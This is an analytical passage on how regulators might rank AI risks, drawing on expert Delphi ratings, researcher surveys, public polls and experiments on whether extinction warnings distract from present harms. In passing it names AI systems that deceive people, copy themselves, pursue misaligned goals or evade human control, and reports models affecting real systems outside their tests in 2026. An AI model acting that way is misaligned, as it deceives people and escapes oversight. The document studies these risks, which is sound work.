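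| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95 per cent interval | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | 71 |

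"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so a regulator should treat all five as tied. They differ more in their chance of catastrophe, and ranking by that figure would change the list. Experts gave misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals in conflict with human ones, about a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. That was higher than for false information, but misalignment missed the top five by mean severity. A risk can also have a high mean because it is very likely to do moderate harm. One expert on discrimination put 70 points on level 3, 30 on level 4 and none on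 catastrophe, which gives a mean severity of 3.3, not far below the top five.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are related. It would be 85 per cent if the 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, but only 10 per cent if all 18 answers described the same event. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining the figures, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

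The five risks overlap considerably. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, an attack with it would belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the developer had skipped its tests to beat a rival, the attack would also belong under competitive dynamics. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study and calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A regulator that treats the five risks as separate problems would count some of the same deaths several times. It might also miss that slowing the race between developers could reduce several of the other risks.

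### Where bias, privacy and transparency came

Discrimination, unequal performance across groups, loss of privacy and lack of transparency all fell outside the top five, so none had a mean severity above 3.44. Under pragmatic mitigations, the experts gave every risk on the list at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and gave five risks more than 10 per cent. These four were not among those five, so their chances were between 5 and 10 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for misalignment and 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities. With mitigations, the experts therefore rated dangerous capabilities at most about two and a half times as likely as discrimination to cause a catastrophe, a much smaller difference than one would expect from the public argument between the two camps.

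One reason may be that ordinary losses can add up to a catastrophe on this scale. An expert who expected AI bias to affect recruitment, insurance and loans wrote that pragmatic measures would struggle to keep the cost below $20 billion a year. Over five years, that comes to $100 billion, the threshold for the top level. A weapons expert who put points on the same level may have been thinking of a million deaths.

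The positions of some risks in the ranking are a poor guide to their importance. The scale left out harm to AI systems, so Saeri and colleagues told experts to adapt the column for human rights when they rated AI welfare. Experts found this difficult, and Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their charts and warned against reading the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. The ratings for lack of transparency should be read with some of the same caution, because the scale has no column for it either.

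A regulator with a narrower remit may also need a different ranking. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable parts of the economy overall. They gave health care a median vulnerability rating of 4 out of 5 for both discrimination and loss of privacy. A health regulator would have good reason to rank those two risks near the top of its own list, wherever they fall on the general one.

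### What the experts expected mitigation to achieve

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities, to 12 per cent; by 9 points for weapons and cyberattacks, also to 12 per cent; by 8 points for misalignment, to 9 per cent; and by 10 points for competitive dynamics, to 7 per cent. For power centralization, it fell from 18 to 11 per cent. Even with mitigations, environmental harm had a 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and inequality an 11 per cent chance.

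The ranking by chance of catastrophe changes with the scenario. Under business as usual, the experts gave competitive dynamics a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, but it dropped out of the leading group in the scenario where governments and companies make an effort. Environmental harm and inequality joined that group because the experts expected them to persist. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", since the companies that build AI are well placed to capture its benefits.

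Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons for the larger falls. The experts may have thought those risks easier to reduce or known of measures already under way, or the risks may have started higher. The study cannot separate these explanations, so the falls are not a reliable measure of what regulation could achieve. The scenario's description was also only one sentence long, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a licensing law. The team kept it short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would mean little even to experts.

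### Why severity and concern gave different rankings

The team also showed all 272 experts the full list and asked them to choose up to three risks that most concerned them over the same five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5 per cent) and disinformation and influence (22.1 per cent). Dangerous capabilities and "loss of consensus reality", in which personalised falsehoods leave people without shared facts, each had 21.6 per cent. If every expert had chosen three risks and the choices had been spread evenly, each risk would have had 12.5 per cent, so the top risk had only about twice an equal share.

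Overreliance on AI, such as trusting a chatbot in a medical emergency or becoming emotionally dependent on one, came 8th by concern but 20th by severity. Part of the difference arises because only people who claimed expertise in overreliance rated its severity, while everyone could choose it as a concern. The severity question also tied each level to outcomes such as deaths, financial losses and the collapse of democracy. Someone worried about millions of people losing skills and friendships would have found little on that scale to match, but could still choose overreliance as a concern because that question had no scale.

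Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations: risks outside people's own field may come to mind easily, or the scale may leave out something experts care about. The study's data are public, so an analyst could test this by comparing the choices of experts on overreliance with everyone else's. If the experts on overreliance were just as likely to choose overreliance, the scale would be the more likely cause, and a regulator would have a reason to add the missing harms to the scale.

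The concern ranking has its own weakness because it lists disinformation and loss of consensus reality separately, though they are closely related. Anyone worried about both had to use two of their three choices. A single category would have received between 22.1 and 43.7 per cent, depending on how many people chose both, and might easily have overtaken weapons.

### What 4,260 AI researchers worried about

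A much larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), produced very different results. It covered 4,260 people who had published AI papers since 2020. The team, at University College London (UCL), emailed 99,516 authors chosen at random from those who had posted papers in four fields of computer science on a preprint website. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. About 77 per cent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and 81 per cent were men.

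One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers read 3,718 answers and sorted them into 51 categories, with up to three categories for an answer that mentioned several things. The table shows some of the results.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
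| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| "Black box" systems that nobody can explain | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

No single worry dominates, with bias, privacy, and alignment and control almost level and existential risk slightly behind. O'Donovan and colleagues present the figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention that AI safety research gives to speculative long-term dangers. The figure is good evidence that extinction was not the main worry of most researchers in mid-2024, but much weaker evidence of how likely they thought it was, because someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about losing her job.

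They also criticise an earlier survey, from 2023, that asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent. They argue that asking this treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how diverse and uncertain their opinions are. That is a fair objection to quoting a single number from such a survey, but a regulator comparing expected losses still needs probabilities, which a list of worries does not provide.

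### How the two studies could differ so much

The Delphi study and the UCL survey differ in almost every respect that could affect a ranking.

| | Delphi study | UCL survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 272 specialists in AI risk | 4,260 authors of AI papers |
| Date | September to November 2025 | June and July 2024 |
| Question | How likely is each level of harm by 2030? | What one thing most worries you? |
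| Categories | 24, fixed in advance | 51, created from the answers |

The UCL survey shows how much the format of a question matters. When it also gave the same researchers a list of possible negative impacts to choose from, their top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Yet privacy and training data together made up at most 5.1 per cent of the answers when the researchers had to think of a worry themselves. A list reminds people of harms they consider serious but wouldn't mention unprompted. It is therefore better for learning what people will accept as a problem, while an open question is better for finding harms that officials have overlooked.

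The ranking also depends on how the answers are grouped. The UCL team counted existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment separately. Their shares add up to 12 per cent, so a combined category would rank ahead of malicious use unless many answers fell into more than one of them. Merging other categories has similar effects. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, and bias and inequality together come to 8.3 per cent. Malicious use must also include some worries about catastrophe, since one of the example answers mentions armed forces. The 3.4 per cent therefore covers only people who wrote about extinction or similar disasters, and the share who worried about catastrophes of any kind was probably higher.

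The choice of respondents affects the ranking. About 8 per cent of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4 per cent of men. If half the respondents had been women, bias would have drawn about 6 per cent and risen from eighth place to fifth, assuming nothing else changed. Answers also differed with beliefs about artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most tasks. About half of the respondents thought it was inevitable. They were much more likely than those who disagreed to worry about existential risk or alignment (5 per cent compared with 1 per cent), and much less likely to worry about hype.

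Both groups also selected themselves to some extent. The 4,260 people in the UCL analysis were 4.3 per cent of those invited; the published response rate of 7.6 per cent includes everyone who started the survey. People who study AI risk for a living, like the Delphi experts, probably chose that work partly because they were worried, while an engineer who improves image recognition may rarely think about catastrophe. The specialists know more about how a particular harm could happen, but the wider group is a better check on whether the specialists' concern is common in the field.

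The difference in date is the hardest to assess. AI systems improved greatly in the 15 months between the two surveys, but nobody asked the same people the same question twice, so we can't tell how much opinions changed. Both surveys also predate the summer of 2026, when models affected real systems outside their tests, so a regulator using either one in late 2026 is relying on judgements made before some of the most relevant evidence existed.

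### Experts and trained forecasters

Specialists are not necessarily good at estimating probabilities. Researchers who study long-range forecasting have found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters" (people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events). Saeri and colleagues chose specialists anyway, because telling 24 technical risks apart requires knowledge that a general forecaster lacks. They accept that the resulting probabilities may be less accurate.

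Saeri and colleagues report that estimates from forecasting tournaments for an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times as high. But the tournaments defined a catastrophe as roughly 800 million deaths, whereas the Delphi study required one million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The different definitions must account for part of the gap, but nobody can tell how much without asking both groups the same question.

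Saeri and colleagues also say that their results are broadly consistent, within a factor of ten, with estimates from forecasting platforms. The platform question they cite is about 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion. That is a thousandth of the deaths and twice the financial loss that they asked experts about, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

Even a tenfold difference in the estimated probability of a catastrophe could change a regulator's priorities. Ranked by expected yearly harm, a catastrophe costing $100 billion, the lowest loss that counts as catastrophic in the Delphi study, would outrank biased hiring that does $1 billion of harm a year if the catastrophe's yearly probability were above 1 per cent. The catastrophe would therefore rank first if its chance over five years were 21.5 per cent, or about 4.7 per cent a year, but biased hiring would rank first if that chance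 were a tenth as large, or about 0.4 per cent a year.

Both groups' estimates are open to doubt. Forecasters tend to start from the record of similar events, and an AI catastrophe has none. Specialists spend their days thinking about how things could go wrong, which may inflate their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor showed that a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill with very small probabilities, so a superforecaster's low estimate does not automatically deserve more trust than a specialist's.

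If all specialists exaggerated by the same factor, their ranking would still be correct. That is a risky assumption in the Delphi design, because a different group rated each risk. Suppose two risks each have a 6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If one group overstates its figure by half and the other doubles its figure, the published estimates will be 9 and 12 per cent, and the second risk will wrongly appear more likely to cause a catastrophe.

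### How to run an expert elicitation

A regulator can avoid some of these problems by running its own elicitation, a systematic collection of expert judgements. It should first state what it wants to compare AI with. Vasco Grilo, a reader commenting on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), wondered how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they barely changed, AI might not have added to the danger and might only have become involved in activities that were already risky.

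One of the Delphi experts raised the same problem with a medical example. Some formulas for estimating kidney function make certain groups of patients look healthier than they are, so fewer of them receive transplants and more die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all of those deaths, or to compare them with what would happen under a more accurate blood test that some patients' insurance might not cover. Asking experts for the expected harm with and without AI would resolve this ambiguity. Having a few experts think aloud as they answer in a small trial, as Saeri and colleagues did, helps catch such problems.

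Specialists should rate the risks they know, but everyone should also rate the same four or five risks, for example one each from weapons, privacy, bias and loss of control. If the weapons specialists give all of these higher probabilities than the privacy specialists do, part of the difference between the two groups' ratings of their own subjects comes from temperament. Trained forecasters can estimate the same probabilities after reading the specialists' reasons. People who have been subject to automated decisions should also take part, because they may know of harms that researchers have missed.

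Between rounds, the organisers have to pass on the experts' reasons without distorting them. In the Delphi study, experts saw charts of the group's answers, a summary of the comments and the comments themselves. An AI system wrote at least one of the summaries, so it was sensible to let experts check it against the original comments. Organisers should also publish the answers from every round. Readers can't tell from the final answers alone whether opinions converged because people learned something or because they disliked standing out. Of the 272 experts, 58 did not complete all three rounds. If sceptics were more likely to drop out, the last round would overstate how much the experts agreed.

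An average doesn't show how much experts disagree. The interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities describes uncertainty about the group's average, and individual experts were much further apart. If all 120 who claimed expertise answered, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 27 percentage points. Since nobody can give a probability below zero, many experts must have answered well below the average and a smaller number far above it. For example, if sixty people say 2 per cent and forty say 50 per cent, the average is 21 per cent, even though nobody gave an answer near that.

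A regulator would learn more from the share of experts who estimate a risk's probability to be above the break-even level. In the comparison with biased hiring, that level is 1 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent over five years, so forty per cent of the experts in this invented group would rank the catastrophe first. The regulator could then ask those experts what they know that the others don't.

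Regulators also need to define consensus carefully. For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, the Delphi study required at least 90 per cent of experts to answer within one point of the median on a five-point scale. When the median is 4, that allows answers of 3, 4 and 5, which run from "moderately" to "extremely" vulnerable. The rule also required a minimum share of experts to choose the median itself, which is 60 per cent in the paper's main text but 50 per cent in its supplement. A regulator should publish one rule before it collects any answers.

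Saeri and colleagues note that experts who disagree about who is vulnerable to a risk mostly disagree about facts, which better evidence could settle, while disagreements about who is responsible for dealing with it are largely about values. The panel generally held the developers of general-purpose models and governments most responsible, but did not reach similar agreement about the firms that supply computing power and data. A legislature would be a better way to resolve that than another round of the survey.

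Finally, experts have to answer a separate question about tractability, meaning how much a given effort would reduce a risk. The Delphi study did not cover it, and Saeri and colleagues say that their ranking reflects perceived danger, not the costs and benefits of acting. They propose another Delphi study to compare possible remedies. The tractability question should name a measure, a budget and a period, such as "If the government spent $50 million a year on inspecting hiring software, how much would wrongful rejections fall within three years?" People who have run inspections or enforced rules should answer it, since someone who understands how a model deceives its testers may not know how quickly an agency can hire inspectors.

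The regulator should also ask whether it is the right body to act. Competitive dynamics shares the highest severity score in the Delphi study, but an agency that licenses medical software can do little about a race between countries. If the experts consider a risk severe and see no affordable way to reduce it, Saeri and colleagues suggest that governments consider restricting use of the systems, pausing development of the most advanced ones, or preparing society for the harm.

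## Asking the public, and testing whether one fear crowds out another

The public would suffer the harms of AI and pay to prevent them, so how bad one kind of harm is compared with another is partly a question for them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) argue in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* that asking them also has a practical benefit, because people are more likely to trust and comply with rules that match their preferences. This claim comes from research on subjects such as energy policy and international law, so they are assuming it holds for AI. Trust is already low in the United States, where 5 per cent of people told Pew Research Center (2026) that they had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, and 67 per cent answered "not too much" or "none".

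The main reason to leave the ranking to experts is that most people know little about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg asked three easy factual questions, including one that asked people to pick the AI company from a list that included a shipping line and an insurer. Only 23 per cent of respondents got all three right. People also tend to judge how common a harm is by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. They are therefore likely to underrate biased hiring, which victims seldom discover, and a catastrophe that has never happened.

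A regulator could ask experts how likely each harm is and ask the public how much each one matters. Ordinary polls mix these two judgements, because someone who ranks bias above catastrophe may care more about fairness or may think the catastrophe won't happen. A better question would give people the probabilities. For example, a pollster could ask them to choose between two programmes with the same cost, one that would prevent 20,000 wrongful job rejections next year and one that would cut the chance of an accident killing a million people from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent. The second programme would prevent an expected 100 deaths. Researchers have mostly asked simpler questions so far.

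### Safety against innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. This randomization lets researchers calculate how much each feature affects people's choices, even if they could not explain those choices themselves. In December 2025, 14,239 adults in seven countries each compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal was meant to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally.

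Changing a proposal's purpose from innovation to safety raised the chance that people would choose it by 12.5 percentage points, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The effect was similar in all three settings, from 11.8 points in policing to 13.7 in warfare.

These figures understate how often people preferred safety, because in about three-sevenths of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose. The last column of the table excludes those pairs and shows approximately how often people chose a proposal aimed at safety over one aimed at innovation.

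| Country | Effect of a safety purpose, in points | Share choosing safety over innovation |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 69% |
| Germany | 21.0 | 68% |
| United States | 16.8 | 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 62% |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 58% |
| India | 3.0 | 53% |
| China | 1.3 | 51% |
| All seven | 12.5 | 61% |

The effects in India and China were too small to be statistically significant. The Indian result is especially uncertain because the survey reached few people with little schooling, and some of them counted as much as 17 average respondents in the weighted results. Without the weights, the preference for safety was significant in both countries.

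The experiment is good evidence that most people in Britain, Germany and the United States would put safety ahead of innovation. However, it does not show how they would rank one AI risk against another, because nobody had to choose between safety and privacy or between safety and fairness. "Safety" also had a broad meaning. The introduction to the policing questions mentioned bias, over-policing and violations of privacy, so a person who worried only about biased face recognition had as much reason to choose safety as one who feared autonomous weapons. The experiment therefore does not justify moving money from a privacy regulator to a safety institute.

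Officials may also misjudge the public if they rely on people like themselves. The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but the difference is large. They could adapt their method to rank AI risks by varying each proposal's cost to taxpayers and the harm it would reduce, such as discrimination or a pandemic started with AI's help.

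### Surveys that compare goals for AI

One survey comes closer to comparing safety with bias. In March 2024, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans to rate from 1 to 7 how important four criteria were "when choosing AI-enabled services". The table shows the average ratings.

| Criterion | United States | Germany |
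|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that accuracy and safety have the strongest support, and suggest that reducing bias has less support because people disagree about what is fair. That fits the German answers, where support for reducing bias is about half a point lower than support for safety. In the United States the gap is 0.11 points, which is too small to base budget decisions on.

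People rated each criterion separately, so they could give all four a 7. They were also answering as customers. Someone may not care whether the chatbot she uses for recipes is biased and still want the government to stop employers from using a biased hiring program. "Safety" here means filtering what an AI system produces, which has little to do with whether anyone could shut the system down.

Fathom's *AI Governance* describes a survey that did force people to choose. Fathom is an American non-profit that takes money from philanthropists but not corporations. The firm Forbes Tate Partners questioned 2,036 people online for the survey between 29 January and 4 February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*. Respondents first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then considered the same principles with a downside attached,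 and finally chose between principles that might conflict.

Child safety was rated highest, at 90 per cent. Mentioning drawbacks made little difference to support for the leading principles. Fathom reports that 87 per cent supported accountability "even if this creates liability risks for companies" and 86 per cent supported verification "even if it slows innovation". But these drawbacks would fall mainly on companies, so it was easy for people to accept them. People no longer agreed when they had to choose between two things they might want themselves. Even on child safety, they were split over whether companies should have to verify that products are safe for children before launch or could release them faster and monitor them afterwards.

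Fathom, which sponsored the survey, wants independent experts to have a larger role in overseeing AI. It publicised the results in *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* while state lawmakers were considering bills on independent verification. That is a reason to read the questions closely, but not to dismiss the results. The choices the publication highlights concern speed, national control and the role of private companies, so they don't help a regulator choose between privacy and catastrophic risk.

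### How wording moves the answer

Fathom's own results depended heavily on the question. When the question mentioned no trade-off, 83 per cent of people supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence until the risks were better understood. Support was 47 per cent when the slowdown required international coordination, and 34 per cent when the United States would have to give up some control over its own decisions. Yet when Fathom asked people to choose between international coordination and full American control, 49 per cent chose coordination and 41 per cent chose control.

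The alternative that respondents are offered matters just as much. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), whose title suggests that the organisation favours AI safety, reports a poll of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The table shows five of the poll's forced-choice questions.

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
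| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres without AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI rules | 38% | 47% |

A ban on more powerful AI won 63 per cent against no regulation but only 21 per cent against mandatory standards. The ban on data centres lost 19 points when the alternative changed, although its wording stayed the same. The descriptions of the options also favoured standards, which would prevent people from using AI to create biological weapons and stop AI from evading human control, whereas "no regulation" left users responsible for any illegal activity. The poll did not offer voters standards against discrimination or privacy violations, so it shows that people support rules on catastrophic risk, but not that they would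 put those rules first.

The institute also asked whether people agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 86 per cent did. The question included no drawbacks, and it is hard to think of a reason to disagree. Asking people whether they agree with a statement also tends to raise agreement, because some people agree with whatever statement they see.

Sometimes the wording of a survey question builds in an assumption. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects governments to require good safeguards, and thinks the danger will then be small, could still agree. A regulator needs to know what people expect both with and without safeguards.

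Demand for AI regulation extends beyond advocacy groups. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 65 per cent thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. But Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked 29th of 39 political issues in importance among Americans, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year.

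Polls usually find that familiar AI harms worry the most people. Anthropic gave Americans a list of 20 possible harms and found that 64 per cent worried about job loss, 56 per cent about becoming unable to think for themselves and 52 per cent about misinformation. These figures count everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so they measure how widespread each concern is, not how strong. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers want the public to press for rules on AI, including its most severe risks, but their result suggests that campaigning directly on extinction would be less effective.

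These findings are compatible with the 86 per cent support for an off switch. People can strongly support a precaution against a remote danger and still worry more often about their jobs, just as most people want nuclear power stations to have emergency shutdown systems but rarely think about them.

### The logic of the distraction claim

Many critics say that warnings of extinction draw attention away from the harms AI is already doing, an objection *Nature*'s editors raised in 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) presents this claim as the conclusion of a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, lets companies turn public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians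 to focus their bills on future systems. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from the real harms of today's AI.

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction caused the rise in investment. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth, since it excited investors and also frightened people who thought AI was advancing too fast. Even if fear of extinction had attracted some of the money, companies could have spent part of it on fixing present problems.

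They also point out that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so executives were not the only people raising the alarm. This reply is weaker because signatures do not show who gets meetings with ministers. Executives could dominate those meetings even if hundreds of professors agreed with them. One member of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so critics may also want someone without that connection to test the argument.

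The effect on legislation is the most plausible part of the claim, because legislative time is limited. To establish it, a critic has to show both that a bill on future systems passed and that, without the warnings, legislators would have spent the time on present harms. Likewise, if a government spends $100 million on a safety institute and would otherwise have spent it on roads, the institute has taken nothing from victims of discrimination.

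### Three experiments on the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI change what people worry about in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

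Each experiment divided people into four main groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

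If the distraction claim were true of individuals, people who had read the extinction headlines would have rated immediate harms lower. The table shows how the headlines changed the average ratings.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
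| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and in the first experiment they also made people more likely to think it could cause immediate harm. These three effects, the two in the top row and the 0.18 below them, are the only ones in the table that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about three of 69 tests would look significant even if the headlines had no effect.

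The fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment was probably due to chance, although a small distraction effect remains possible. People in that experiment who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, which supports the distraction claim, but the result just missed significance after the correction. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one per category. The third experiment's published figures imply a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which excludes a fall as large as the earlier one.

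Participants in the third experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the potential impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is surprising if they took extinction literally. Perhaps they doubted that the existential outcomes would be as bad as described, or most people give any serious harm a high score on a ten-point scale.

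The experiments measured what people thought soon after reading five headlines. Years of news coverage could have a different effect, and participants recruited through an online research platform in 2024 may differ from the public in late 2026. The more important limitation is that participants could raise every rating at once. Someone who rated extinction a 9 could still rate bias a 9, whereas an agency has a fixed number of staff to divide among risks. The first two experiments also asked people to rank outcomes, which is closer to an agency's problem, but the main article focuses on the ratings.

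In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. Her conclusion is consistent with such a trade-off occurring in particular institutions.

### What happens inside institutions

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the experiments can't show how governments respond. They are evidence against distraction in individuals, it says, but leave open how distraction affects agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, political, economic and environmental harms less visible. The Bletchley summit and the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* both left bias to other bodies, which fits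 that argument, but neither shows that anyone cut spending on present harms.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* warns against treating existential risk as the most important AI risk, because wealthy countries then invest heavily in preventing future suffering while ignoring people in poorer countries who are suffering now. Its example is online misinformation in Kenya, which was a problem before modern chatbots existed. This is a serious objection to letting a few rich countries set the international agenda. But a pandemic would probably do the most damage where hospitals are weakest, so poorer countries also have a strong interest in preventing catastrophes.

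Some politicians have clearly heard the extinction warnings and still kept present harms in view. The same article reports that a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. It listed cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation among the near-term security risks, but accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. The committee does not control the budget, so it cannot itself direct money toward the risks it considers more immediate.

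*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues instead that concern about one AI risk tends to increase concern about the rest. Trippenbach and colleagues hope to use this effect, and expect campaigns about jobs and children to create demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Their data on internet searches give them some support. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 statement, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. With so few people looking up extinction, it is hard to argue that it had captured the public's attention. But search data are little guide to the views of ministers and their advisers, who may have read the statement closely.

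Whether two risks compete probably depends on which resource is at stake. A law that makes developers disclose their test results can help both people who worry about bias and people who worry about weapons, so both groups have reason to support it. The groups become rivals when an agency can hire either a discrimination lawyer or a pathogen specialist, but not both. This would explain why Hoes and Gilardi found no lasting distraction among individuals even though campaigners still lose arguments over staff.

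A researcher could test this by checking whether privacy and discrimination enforcement grew more slowly in countries that set up AI safety institutes than in similar countries that did not. The comparison would have to include staff and completed cases as well as budgets, because an agency can keep its funding while its best investigators move to the new institute. A government planning a safety body could make the test much easier by first publishing those figures for its existing regulators.

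## Checking whether a rule for one risk worsens another

A regulator that ranks risks assumes it can reduce each one without affecting the others. In the invented budget, the measure against biased hiring prevented $500 million of expected harm and the measure against data leaks prevented $200 million. Suppose the data-leak measure were a general ban on storing sensitive personal data, and the hiring audits depended on records of applicants' ethnicity. A regulator that bought both measures would prevent only $200 million of harm, less than with the hiring measure alone. Side effects can also help, as when an auditor looking for bias finds a security flaw. Regulators therefore need to know how a rule for one risk affects the others before they rank them.

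### Why a bias audit needs sensitive data

Suppose a program screens 10,000 qualified job applicants and wrongly rejects 1,200 of them, or 12 per cent. It rejects 900 of the 9,000 applicants from the majority group (10 per cent) and 300 of the 1,000 from the minority (30 per cent). The overall figure would be the same if the program rejected 12 per cent of each group, so to find the gap an auditor must know which group each applicant belongs to. But privacy law protects information about ethnicity, religion and health especially strictly. Deleting this information doesn't make the program fair, because it may still use names or postcodes that correlate with ethnicity.

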